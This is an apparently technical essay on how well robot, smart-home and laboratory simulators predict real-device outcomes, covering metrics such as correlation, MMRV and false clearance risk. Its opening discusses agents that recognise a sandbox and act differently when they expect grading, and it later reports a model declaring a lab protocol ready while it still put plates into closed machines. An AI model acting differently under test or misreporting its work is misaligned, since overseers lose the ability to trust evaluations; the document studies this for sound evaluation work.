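An agent may behave differently in a sandbox if it recognises one. Some clues are easy to spot, such as a request to transfer $5 million from an account holding $4,825, or a contradictory request to book both the same cabin class and a different one. The agent might take more care because it expects to be graded, or less because it has worked out that the money is not real, so its score could be too high or too low.

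Pairing tasks, as AgentAbstain does, gives some protection against agents that hold back only because they suspect a test. Both tasks in a pair run in the same kind of sandbox, so such an agent would also fail the task it should do. Pairing doesn't help when the altered detail is what makes the agent suspect a test, because that detail appears only in the task the agent should decline.

A failed test shows that the agent will make the forbidden call under at least some conditions, which is reason enough to limit its access while someone finds out why. A pass is harder to interpret, because an agent that recognised the test may have held back only because it worked out what the tester wanted.

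Making the test look more like ordinary work would help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) takes this approach, simulating a model's use before its release. Realistic requests remove the most obvious clues that it is a test, but they seldom contain the rare situations that matter most for irreversible actions, so testers still have to write some of those themselves.

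Replaying a session is also harder when the agent uses tools, because the tester has to invent a believable reply to any tool call that isn't in the recording. For a robot, that reply has to include camera images that change correctly with every movement of the arm, and only a simulator can supply those.

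## How well robot simulators predict real performance

A robot simulator can run a policy thousands of times without breaking anything. Roboticists test how far they can trust the results by running the same policies in the simulator and on the real robot, then comparing the success rates.

SIMPLER (2024) was the first project to show that a simulator could rank real policies for handling objects. It recreated scenes from earlier real trials, using hand-built geometry, tuned lighting and real photographs as backgrounds. A flat photograph looks right only from where the camera stood, so SIMPLER cannot test policies that use a moving camera on the robot's wrist, as most newer ones do. Its ranking also agreed only weakly with the real one in a later study of five policies, which used 1,115 real episodes and three simulators (cited in Hickok, 2026, *SO-101 Bench*).

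### Building the copy

Newer projects build the simulated scene from video. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a two-to-five-minute recording of the workspace, with a patterned board in view to give the scale. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, then fills a virtual space with small coloured discs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the video, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It also uses the discs to derive a solid surface for simulated objects to rest on or hit. The tester films the robot separately, and the software attaches each of the robot's discs to a section of the arm so that the image moves with the joints. For loose objects, an AI model turns a few photographs into a 3D shape, estimating the sides that the photographs don't show. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and less than an hour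 overall.

The software can render the discs from any angle, including the wrist camera's, but the pictures differ slightly from real ones. A missing shadow that a person would overlook can change what a policy does. When Jain and colleagues combined real arm movements with simulated pictures, they found that the pictures caused most of the error. They therefore trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this step, the simulator could not rank the policies reliably. But the extra training changes the policy, so an operator who installs the original version is relying on a test of a slightly different one.

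In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) corrected the colours in the simulator's images without changing the policies. They had scanned the scene with a phone, which records colours differently from the robot's cameras. To correct for this, they photographed the scene with the robot's cameras, rendered the same views from the scan, and fitted a formula that converts the phone's colours into the robot's.

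The simulator also needs values for how heavy, slippery and stiff objects are. Jain and colleagues mostly used the physics software's defaults and let the user estimate each object's mass. Zhang and colleagues modelled each soft object as small masses joined by springs, then adjusted the springs until the model moved like the real object in a video of someone handling it. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) used the scan only for the pictures and ran the physics in a much simpler world containing the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface.

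The simulated arm must also respond to commands as the real one does. For X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), engineers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and tuned two controller settings until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path to within millimetres.

Before each real trial, the operator has to put the objects where they were in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues overlaid the simulated starting scene on the live camera image so the operator could move the real objects until the two lined up. A program with access to the exact position of every object usually scores the simulated trials, while a person usually scores the real ones.

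### Two measures of agreement

Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the simulated success rates follow a straight line when plotted against the real ones. If policy i succeeds at rate xᵢ on the robot and yᵢ in the simulator, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies, then:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

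Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which SIMPLER's developers introduced, measures how badly the simulator gets the order wrong:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |xᵢ − xⱼ| × vᵢⱼ )

Here N is the number of policies, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if policy i does worse than policy j in simulation or on the real robot, but not both, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 0 if the simulator ranks every pair correctly.

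Here are four invented policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest wrongly ordered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 75% | 0.10 |
| C | 40% | 80% | 0.10 |
| D | 20% | 50% | 0 |

The real rates average 45% and the simulated rates 75%. With the rates written as fractions, r = 0.11 / √(0.13 × 0.105), or about 0.94. The simulator puts only B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.10, in the wrong order, so MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.05.

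Every simulated rate is 25 to 40 points too high, even though both numbers look excellent. If an operator required a success rate of at least 75%, A, B and C would pass in simulation, but their real rates would be too low. Correlation cannot reveal this problem because adding the same number of points to every simulated rate leaves r unchanged.

MMRV can also mislead, because it counts a tie only against the policy that is worse on the real robot. If all four policies always failed in a simulator, the operator could not use it to rank them, but it would score 0.25, better than the 0.40 for a simulator that reversed their order. Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they tested Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator, on threading a rope through a clip. Nearly every policy did badly in Isaac Lab, and r was only 0.24. Yet its MMRV of 0.27 was better than the 0.34 for their own simulator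 without the colour correction, which had an r of 0.71.

### What the paired tests found

| Study | Compared on the real robot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies in 6 scenes, 20 trials per policy in each scene | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 types of policy at several stages of training, on 3 tasks, 16 to 27 trials per stage | 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the task |
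| Hickok | 5 policies on the same 45 layouts, one trial per layout | 0.90 |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 policies on 2 tasks, 15 trials per policy on each task | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *X2Real Technical Report* | 1 policy on 8 tasks | 0.96 on 5 general tasks, 0.74 on all 8 |

These results are much better than those from older benchmarks. Jain and colleagues also ran their policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks that does not copy any particular real workspace. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, even though their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

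Zhang and colleagues' result is the most surprising, because two of their three tasks involved soft objects, which are hard to simulate. The robot had to pack a plush toy into a box, thread the rope and push a T-shaped block. Removing the simulator's colour correction did the most harm on the block task, where the correlation between simulated and real results (r) fell from 0.92 to 0.53, and removing the fitted springs did the most harm on the toy task, where it fell from 0.94 to 0.69. A tester can't assume that improving only the pictures or only the physics will be enough. The simulator also reproduced changes in performance during training. One policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot, so a developer could have used the simulator to choose which version to keep.

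Hickok tested four learned policies and an agent in which a language model plans the work and one of those policies does the grasping. They succeeded in 84%, 67%, 56%, 49% and 24% of simulated episodes but only 64%, 53%, 24%, 18% and 16% of real ones. The simulator ranked the five correctly but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place, which counted as a failure. A policy called GR00T N1.7 put a single object into the bin in nine out of nine simulated episodes but only three out of nine real ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulator to between 70% and 90% of their real size.

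Hickok's advice to treat a simulated success rate as an upper bound is reasonable for this simulator but not for simulators in general. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the simulated rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones, except in one case where the two matched. With 15 trials, that gap is only about one or two episodes, so it may partly be due to chance. An operator can't correct for the error without knowing its direction, which can only be found by running real trials.

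X Square Robot compared one policy across several tasks, so the X2Real correlations, unlike the others, show how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which policy is best. Even fairly similar success rates can hide a difference in behaviour. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real episodes and 80% of simulated ones, but the real robot could pick up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated robot needed repeated tries in nearly every episode, and ten in one example. Extra tries hardly matter with a spoon, but each one could break a glass vial.

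### Why a handful of policies is weak evidence

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates can easily arise by chance when only a few policies are compared. If the two rates were unrelated and each followed a normal distribution, r would exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time with three policies, 5% with four and 2% with five. Rankings can also match by chance, since a simulator that put three policies in a random order would get the order right one time in six.

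The value of r also depends on which policies are tested. Dropping D, the weakest policy in the invented example, lowers r from 0.94 to 0.84, even though the simulator is the same. Sato and colleagues trained one of their policies from scratch to get a wider range of success rates. This is a sensible way to check that a simulator separates good policies from bad ones, but most operators have to choose between several good ones, which is harder.

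Zhang and colleagues have more data points because they tested each policy at several stages of its training. But two stages of the same policy are likely to fail in similar ways, so testing both adds less evidence than testing two unrelated policies.

Real success rates are uncertain, so even when a simulator's ranking matches the real one perfectly, the match can be partly luck. In Hickok's tests, the two weakest policies succeeded in eight and seven of the 45 real episodes, so two different outcomes could have reversed their order. The top policy beat the next by 29 episodes to 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hickok gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.97 for the correlation, and treats the result as evidence about the ranking rather than a precise calibration.

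A good correlation also applies only to the policies, tasks and equipment tested, as SIMPLER's later results show. These studies support using a simulator to choose which policies to test on the real robot, where a wrong choice wastes some trials, but not to establish a success rate. That requires real trials, perhaps combined with simulated ones.

### Predicting accidents

A robot can complete its task and still act unsafely along the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) sets safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks, such as not knocking anything over, or closing a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rules at every step but never stops the robot. With policies trained for these tasks, the robot broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of successful episodes.

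Policies without that training kept to the rules in 78% to 83% of episodes, but in half to four-fifths of those episodes the robot never touched any of the relevant objects. Because a robot that does nothing also looks safe, Peng and colleagues use safe success as their main measure, which requires the robot to finish the task without breaking a rule.

They then compared the three strongest policies in the simulator and on a real arm. The policies had to retrieve an object from a cluttered table and open a drawer after clearing its path, under both familiar and altered conditions. Each of the 12 combinations of policy, task and condition had 30 simulated and 30 real episodes. The simulator ranked the policies correctly for safe success in all four combinations of task and condition, and simulated and real results were strongly correlated (r = 0.88). For the rate of rule-breaking, there was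 almost no correlation (r = 0.09). When the simulator ranked one policy ahead of another on that measure, the order was the same on the real robot in only two of six cases.

The simulator's accurate ranking of policies by safe success is therefore weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Safe success depends partly on ordinary success, which the simulator predicted well (r = 0.91). In the main simulated tests under familiar conditions, no policy broke a rule on the clutter tasks, so the safe success rate on those tasks was the same as the success rate. A simulator could rank policies correctly by safe success even if it couldn't predict which one causes more accidents.

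Some of the disagreement may arise because the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones and because a person, rather than the program, judged the real episodes. The same kind of accident did happen in both settings, though, with one policy opening the drawer only after knocking over an object in the simulator and on the real arm. An operator could use the simulator to learn which accidents to prepare for, but not to estimate how often they will happen.

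### Simulators learned from video

Conventional simulators need someone to supply a model of every object, so a scene with a laptop, a pair of scissors and a human hand is slow to build. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) replaces the physics software with Veo 2, a video-generating model, which the team trained further on recordings of robots at work. Given the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, the model generates the result, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

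The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video simulator ranked the versions accurately, although it underestimated their success rates. The team also used an image editor to add soft toys, coloured cloths and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, then recreated those scenes with real objects. In all, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that having to pick up an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most and that added toys would hurt it least, and trials on the real robot confirmed this. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, though it covered only four kinds of change. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush into a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

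The safety tests are the most useful part for evaluating costly or irreversible actions. The team had a language model select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where a tester could not tell from the first picture and the instruction alone whether the robot would act safely. In one generated video, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The real robot did the same things when the team recreated both scenes with real props.

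Working in this order is useful because the tester finds the hazard without risk and then needs only a few careful physical trials to confirm it. But Choromanski and colleagues report examples rather than rates, so their results don't show how many predicted hazards would be false alarms or how many real ones the simulator would miss. A set of harmless videos is therefore not evidence that a robot is safe.

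A video model can also generate physically impossible events. In one of the team's videos, an extra object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The model was especially unreliable when simulating contact with small objects. Jain and colleagues had worse results with Ctrl-World, a video model that anyone can download. It often generated false events when the robot touched an object, and it clearly misranked their policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. Hickok cites research in which publicly released models often predicted success for episodes that had failed. A tester who uses such a model should therefore check it against known failures as well as known successes.

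### Contact, soft materials and long tasks

The three tasks that lowered X2Real's correlation from 0.96 to 0.74 all require precise contact: placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking three cups. On the glasses task, the policy succeeded in 70% of real episodes and none of the simulated ones. Small errors in the simulator made the first attempt more likely to fail, as they did with the spoon. The robot can try again with the spoon, which is much the same after a failed grasp, but the legs of the glasses may fold, leaving them in a state that wasn't in the policy's training data.

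In this case the simulator underestimated the robot's performance, and a developer relying on it might have rejected a useful policy. A simulator can just as easily overestimate performance, as with Hickok's heavy bin. For a task that allows only one attempt, the tester should compare first attempts in the simulator and on the robot, because a final success rate can include runs that succeeded only after several failed tries.

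Soft objects are hard to simulate because a rope or a plush toy can bend in so many ways. Zhang and colleagues could not get Isaac Lab to simulate grasping the plush toy stably, so they left that task out of the comparison. Their own simulator worked, but only after they fitted it to a video of each object. When they gave the whole rope the same stiffness, it failed to enter the clip. Hickok and Sato and colleagues used only rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues warn that soft objects and complex contact are still difficult to simulate. Their high correlations are therefore no reason to trust a simulated test of folding cloth or handling tubing.

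Small simulator errors build up over long tasks. Suppose a robot completes each step 95% of the time in the simulator and 90% of the time in reality, and the steps are independent. The simulator overestimates success by five percentage points on one step, but over ten steps it predicts a success rate of about 60% when the real rate is about 35%. Video simulators must also keep the picture consistent, and Choromanski and colleagues say that generating a minute or more of reliable video from several cameras is still an unsolved problem.

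Simulators can also hide how long an agent takes to think. Hickok's language-model agent took a median of 197 seconds per real episode, compared with 38 seconds for the policy that did its grasping. The simulator paused while the agent was thinking, and the real arm held still, so the delay did not count against the time limit. The delay makes little difference when the objects sit on a table, but on a moving conveyor, the part would move out of reach before the agent decided how to pick it up.

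## When a pass in simulation fails on the real device

A simulator can rank agents correctly and still be wrong about many individual passes. A correct ranking is enough for an operator choosing between two policies, but an operator about to let an agent use up the last of a sample needs to know whether one particular pass will hold on the real device. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers rarely measure this.

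In Hickok's trials, the simulator ranked all five policies correctly, but 57 of the 126 episodes that succeeded in simulation failed when the robot attempted the same layout. Only 10 episodes failed in simulation but succeeded on the robot.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures for such paired results. If S is the verdict in simulation and R is the verdict on the real device, for the same scenario and the same definition of success, then:

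Verdict fidelity = P(S = R)

False clearance risk = P(R = fail | S = pass)

Verdict fidelity is how often the simulated and real verdicts agree. In Hickok's trials, they agreed 158 times out of 225, or 70%. False clearance risk is how often a pass in simulation is followed by a failure on the real device, which happened in 57 of 126 cases, or 45%.

For irreversible actions, false clearance risk matters more than verdict fidelity, because agreement on failures can keep fidelity high even when passes in simulation are unreliable. Suppose 90 of 100 episodes fail in both settings and the other ten pass only in simulation. Verdict fidelity is 90%, but every episode that passed in simulation failed on the real device. Both measures leave out trials with no usable verdict, so testers should also report the number of such trials. Otherwise, they could improve their figures by discarding the trials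 that were hardest to judge.

### A smart home with a camera watching

Zhan and colleagues measured these quantities in a home with ordinary smart lights and battery-powered door sensors, all run by the program Home Assistant. The simulator was SimuHome, a public benchmark for agents that control smart homes. In the main tests, they used a fixed plan to send the same commands to the home and the simulator, then checked the result in each after the same delay. The delays ranged from a twentieth of a second to long enough for the light to settle.

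The team used a camera to judge what the real lights did, but first tested whether it could tell on from off. The camera's brightness readings for the two states had to differ by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the normal variation between frames. When there were several lights, switching one could change the reading for another by at most half as much as switching that other light did. If the camera failed these checks, the system recorded no visual verdict.

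Without the checks, three bad sessions would have produced verdicts that looked as good as any others. The team threw out the first pilot session because the camera's exposure had drifted. It lost two later sessions to daylight, one at dusk, when the camera could no longer separate the lights from each other, and one at midday, when on and off looked too similar.

### Four meanings of success

SimuHome passed all 240 trials with the lights. Whether those passes held depended on what "success" meant:

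| Meaning of success | What had to be true | Failed on the device | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported completion | The software shows the new state as soon as the command returns | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| Reported state | The software shows the new state at the chosen check time | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| Visible effect | The camera sees the new state at the chosen check time | 42 of 240 | 17.5% |
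| Settled effect | The light is in the requested state once it has had time to settle | 0 of 240 | 0% |

All four rows describe the same 240 commands. Since the simulator passed everything, verdict fidelity is simply 100% minus the risk in each row.

The differences come from timing. The software had not yet updated its record of the light when a command returned, so reported completion always failed. It updated the record soon afterwards, and all 20 failures of reported state came from the shortest check, 0.05 seconds after the command. The lights were slower because they take a moment to dim when switched off, and the camera still detected a light as on in some checks as late as 0.25 seconds after the command. No light failed the camera check when switching on.

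In an earlier pilot, an agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later, five times. The simulator passed all five attempts, and the home's software usually reported the light as off, but the camera showed it still on at every check. The light did go off each time, but only after the check.

An operator who cares only about the final state could accept these passes. They become a problem when the agent's next action depends on the last one having taken effect. A quarter-second delay doesn't matter for a lamp, but a robot that reaches into a machine as soon as the software reports that the machine has stopped could do so while the blades are still slowing down.

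When someone switched on a television by other means, the home's software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. The agent's own command to switch it on sometimes worked only on a retry, but when it did work, it also corrected the reported state. A door sensor recorded 85 changes when the team opened and closed the contact 20 times, so an agent counting openings would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

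The team then replaced the fixed plan with live agents. One agent, which planned its steps before acting, took the expected actions in all 32 trials and produced the same pattern of 32, 4, 12 and 0 failures. Another, which decided each step as it went, took the expected actions in only 23 trials, did something else in six and did nothing in three, so the team gave no failure rates for it. A paired test works only if the agent does the same thing in both places, which limits the method for open-ended work, where an agent may never repeat itself exactly.

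### Predicting which passes will fail

If false clearances follow a pattern, a tester could predict them without trying every action on the real device. Zhan and colleagues sorted their earlier trials into classes by the kind of success, the direction (on or off) and the route the command took. For each class they estimated the risk as:

r = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

n is the number of passes in the class, and k is how many of them failed on the device. The added terms keep the estimated risk from being exactly 0% or 100% after only a few trials. With five passes, the estimate is 8% if none fail and 92% if all do.

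The team froze this risk profile before testing it on a route they had never measured with real devices, in which a door sensor switches a lamp. For this test, the passes came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The team scored each forecast by the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

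| Forecast | 3 sessions, natural light | 8 sessions, controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Main baseline, using only the route and the delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of each device's usual delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The risk profile beat the main baseline in all eleven sessions. In the eight controlled sessions, trusting every pass was worse than guessing 50% each time. But the simple lookup beat the profile by a wide margin in seven of those eight. The profile scored better than the lookup in the three earlier sessions, though that difference could be due to chance.

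The eleven wins are also weaker evidence than they seem. Six of the eight controlled sessions had the same outcome in all 12 trials, so they mostly repeated one result. An operator whose devices work in steady conditions should measure how long each one takes and use those times. A profile like this one may help with a combination that nobody has measured yet, but the evidence comes from one route in one home.

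The team repeated the comparison at two other sites, without the risk profile or the live agents. It ran 120 trials in an office with a webcam and 80 in a second home, where it relied on software reports alone. There were no false clearances in reported completion, reported state or settled effect. The software that ran those lights changed its record only after the device had confirmed the command, so the record could not show a change before the light made it. The second home also had software that reported a change 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device made it. Neither site could time visible changes of less than a second, so these results don't show that the visible effect was on time.

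The tests used only lights and other harmless devices, so they are not evidence that a laboratory pump or an industrial robot would fail at the same rates. The method should carry over better. A tester can choose the definition of success that matters, check the instrument that will measure it, and run the same scenario in simulation and on the real device.

### Asking a second simulator

Checking a pass in a second simulator is much cheaper than running a real device, but the second simulator can miss the same failures. Zhan and colleagues checked 160 of their light trials with S5-HES, another smart-home simulator. It updates only every tenth of a second, so it could not be used for the 40 trials with the shortest delay. On the other 120, its results always matched SimuHome's, but 21 of the trials that passed in both simulators failed the visible-effect test on the real lights.

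Requiring both simulators to pass lowered the false clearance risk for visible effect from 18.75% to 17.5%. The second simulator caught nothing, and the whole improvement came from giving up a quarter of the trials.

Agreement between simulators helps only when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly passes 10% of the scenarios that fail in reality. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass only 1% of those scenarios. If their errors all come from leaving out the same thing, such as the time a lamp takes to dim, both will wrongly pass the same 10%.

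Results from research on self-driving cars are more favourable. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping software in two simulators built with different technology and found that the pair predicted failures better than either one alone. However, they compared those predictions with failures in a third simulation, a digital twin of a small model car, rather than with failures of the physical car.

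Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used agreement between simulators to confirm failures instead of passes. They counted a failure as genuine if it occurred in all three simulators. By that measure, 70% of the failures they found by searching with two simulators together were genuine, compared with 47% with one. This is a sensible use of agreement because wrongly confirming a failure wastes an engineer's time, which is less serious than the crash that can result from wrongly confirming a pass.

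The danger lies in scenarios that a system passes in simulation but would fail on the real device. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified driving simulators with slower, more detailed ones. The fast versions gave the car the exact positions of obstacles and simplified how it moved. Fast and detailed simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but most of these results were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. When the researchers reran a sample of fast-simulator passes in the detailed simulators, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test. An overall agreement rate would have hidden these failures, and a real car might have failed in still more scenarios.

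Different tests that use simulated software tools can also miss the same problems, because most assume that the tools work. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 tool-use tasks and added faults that developers had reported in real systems. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40 points, and an error message in reply to the first tool call lowered it by about 30. Larger models did not reliably handle either of these two faults better.

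These figures don't estimate the risk of false clearance in real deployments, because the team inserted a fault into every altered task and most of the models were small. The scoring also suits reversible actions better than irreversible ones. A model got full credit for retrying the correct call after a timeout, but if the call was a payment, the first one may have gone through and the retry would duplicate it. An operator who adds such faults to a sandbox should check for duplicate actions as well as for the retry.

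### Robot programs that mostly carried over

In two projects from autumn 2026, AI agents rebuilt real workspaces in simulation, wrote robot programs there, and then ran them on the real robot. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started with a video of each workspace and used the robot's known dimensions to work out the scale. One agent then edited the simulated scene until its colours and distances were close enough to the video, and another checked that objects could rest, move and be grasped. A coding agent developed each program in three stages, first with the objects' exact positions, then with only camera images, and finally with camera images and random changes to the scene.

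Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation. Two of those 10 then failed on the robot, a false clearance risk of 20%, though with only ten passes the true figure could be far higher or lower. All 18 scenes had passed the visual check, including those for the eight tasks that failed in simulation, so a task can fail even in a scene that looks right. The check was also loose. It allowed an average depth error of up to 15 centimetres, measured against distances estimated from the same video.

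The real robot also had help from an agent that kept notes from the simulation, looked at the scene more often and could change its approach after a failed attempt. A fixed program would not have had this help. The 8 out of 10 result is for a program together with an agent that can repair it, so it is less reassuring when only one attempt is possible.

The same project reports that an older system, Instruct2Act, completed 7 tasks in simulation and 5 on the robot. That gives a "conversion" of 71%, but the share of simulation passes that also succeeded on the robot could be lower, because some of the five real successes may have been tasks that failed in simulation. The project explains this difference, which is easy to miss when both kinds of percentage appear in the same column.

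In *ReSkill*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) froze their programs and success criteria before the real trials, and no AI agent could change a program during them. On eight tasks with ten trials each, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the robot. The simulated and real trials were not paired, so these totals don't give the false clearance risk. On six of the tasks, however, every simulated trial passed, so any real failure contradicted the simulation. The robot failed 8 of the 60 real trials of these tasks (13%), even on jobs as simple as putting an apple in a bowl.

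In six of the 18 real failures, reflections or overlapping objects caused errors in the software that finds objects in the camera image. Eight came from physical contact, such as a brush losing hold of the block it was sweeping or a block slipping as one arm passed it to the other. In the remaining four, as in the smart-home case, the program incorrectly determined whether a step was finished, so it started the next one too early or too late.

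### An endoscope that lunged

Offline replay requires fewer resources than simulation. The tester feeds recorded images to a controller and examines the commands it would have sent. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that looked sound in replay and then failed every physical attempt.

The task was to guide a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, into an opening in a benchtop model. A coding agent built a controller by combining two skills from existing recordings, steering towards a target and moving forward through a model colon. The controller steered until four predictions in a row were for little bending, which suggested that the endoscope was lined up, and then pushed forward. In replay, it selected pushing more often when the target was well aligned, as intended.

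On the real endoscope, the agent failed all 16 attempts. Each time, the endoscope lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds of the start, and a person had to press the emergency stop. The team ended the test after the sixteenth stop. A single lunge like this could do lasting harm in a patient.

Replay could not have shown this, because the recordings contained no lunges and so no images of what follows one. They also gave the controller no example of stopping on contact. Even a low error in replay proves little, since Ng and colleagues found that a program that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded action had a lower error than their best learned controller, though it could not have steered an endoscope.

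The physical failures led the team to drop a second design with the same weakness without testing it, and to choose a controller that could learn to stop, with a separate limit on how sharply it could speed up. The controller's first version succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts and needed five emergency stops. After three rounds of changes, which drew on both successful and failed attempts, it succeeded in 17 of 21 and needed no emergency stops.

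### How much evidence a simulator needs

Replay fails the most basic requirement for a test of an agent, that the world should respond to what the agent does. Simulators that generate video can fail it too, while looking convincing. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for them:

- **L0:** The video looks realistic.
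- **L1:** Different actions lead to suitably different videos.
- **L2:** The simulator is accurate within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it rejects tests outside them.
- **L3:** A tester can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure.
- **L4:** Simulated results correlate with real ones within the stated conditions.

They applied parts of the first three levels to two driving simulators, Vista and Epona. Vista's video was slightly more realistic by the standard measure, but it was worse at showing what the policy had done. The car made the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of Vista's videos, compared with 54% of Epona's and the 12.5% expected by chance. Epona also stayed close to the commanded path for twice as long, though still for only 3.2 seconds.

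The top level's requirements are too weak. Hickok's simulated results correlated strongly with the real ones, yet nearly half of the simulated passes failed on the robot. Before anyone relies on a single pass for an irreversible action, the simulator's false clearance risk should also be measured for that kind of action, using the definition of success the operator needs.

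## Digital twins of laboratories and industrial plants

Builders of a digital twin can measure the equipment they are copying, but they still have to decide what to leave out. Laboratory twins usually track where the plates are and which devices are open, and some also track how much liquid each container holds. Chemical reactions and equipment wear are much harder to simulate. A twin can therefore be reliable for detecting some kinds of mistake but useless for others, and an operator needs to know which ones it can detect before letting an agent use up a sample.

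### One protocol from request to robot

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe a system, built at Argonne National Laboratory, that turns plain-English requests into commands for a set of laboratory robots. They tested it on qPCR, a standard method that copies a stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it, with a glowing dye to show whether the copying worked. The protocol takes 18 robot steps. A pipetting robot fills a plate of small wells, then an arm carries the plate in turn to a machine that seals it with film, a thermocycler that heats and cools it, a machine that peels the film off, and a reader that measures the glow.

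One language model first drafts the protocol as numbered instructions in English, and another checks it for missing details and inconsistent volumes. This check often fails, but it is the only automatic step likely to catch a wrong volume, because the digital twin used later does not simulate liquid. When the request did not specify the volumes, only GPT-5, of the five models tested in this arrangement, calculated them correctly.

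A model then translates the instructions into a file of robot commands. MADSci, the laboratory's control software, checks that the file has every required field and that each robot listed in it exists and can carry out its commands. A command to put a plate into the thermocycler passes this check even if the lid will be closed at that point, since the command itself is valid.

The twin is meant to catch that kind of mistake. The team took computer models of the robots, added working joints and solid surfaces, and positioned them according to measurements of the room. MADSci runs exactly as it does in the real laboratory, but its commands go to the simulated robots. The run stops if objects collide unexpectedly, the arm reaches for a plate that isn't there, or a position is out of reach. The model that wrote the protocol then gets a description of the error in English.

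Five of the six models tested at this stage did not open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting the plate, which could have damaged the real equipment. All five corrected this by their second or third run in the twin. Asking a model to check its own work was less effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a harder protocol with two plates and no twin, detected that both plates would end up in the reader and rearranged them. It then declared the protocol ready, even though the protocol still put plates into closed machines.

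The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote a protocol that passed every check in the digital twin but never removed the film sealing the plate. A sealed plate can go into the reader without a collision, but the readings would be wrong. A researcher noticed the missing step during the human review that every protocol goes through before it reaches the robots.

Hsu and colleagues ran one qPCR protocol on the real equipment. The test wells glowed, the control wells stayed dark, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist had obtained by hand. This is encouraging, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the twin would pass a protocol that would fail on real equipment. They checked a longer cell-staining protocol only in software and with an expert, because the laboratory had no automated plate washer or suitable microscope.

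Other laboratories have added limits on individual commands, a separate release step and a way to update the twin after each run. Each step stops different mistakes:

| Step | What it can catch | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and capability check | A missing field, an unknown robot, an unsupported action | A valid command at the wrong time |
| Rule check | A voltage, volume or temperature beyond a set limit | A wrong value within the limit |
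| Run in the twin | Collisions, closed lids, missing plates, steps in an impossible order | Unexpected chemistry, worn parts, a mislabelled bottle |
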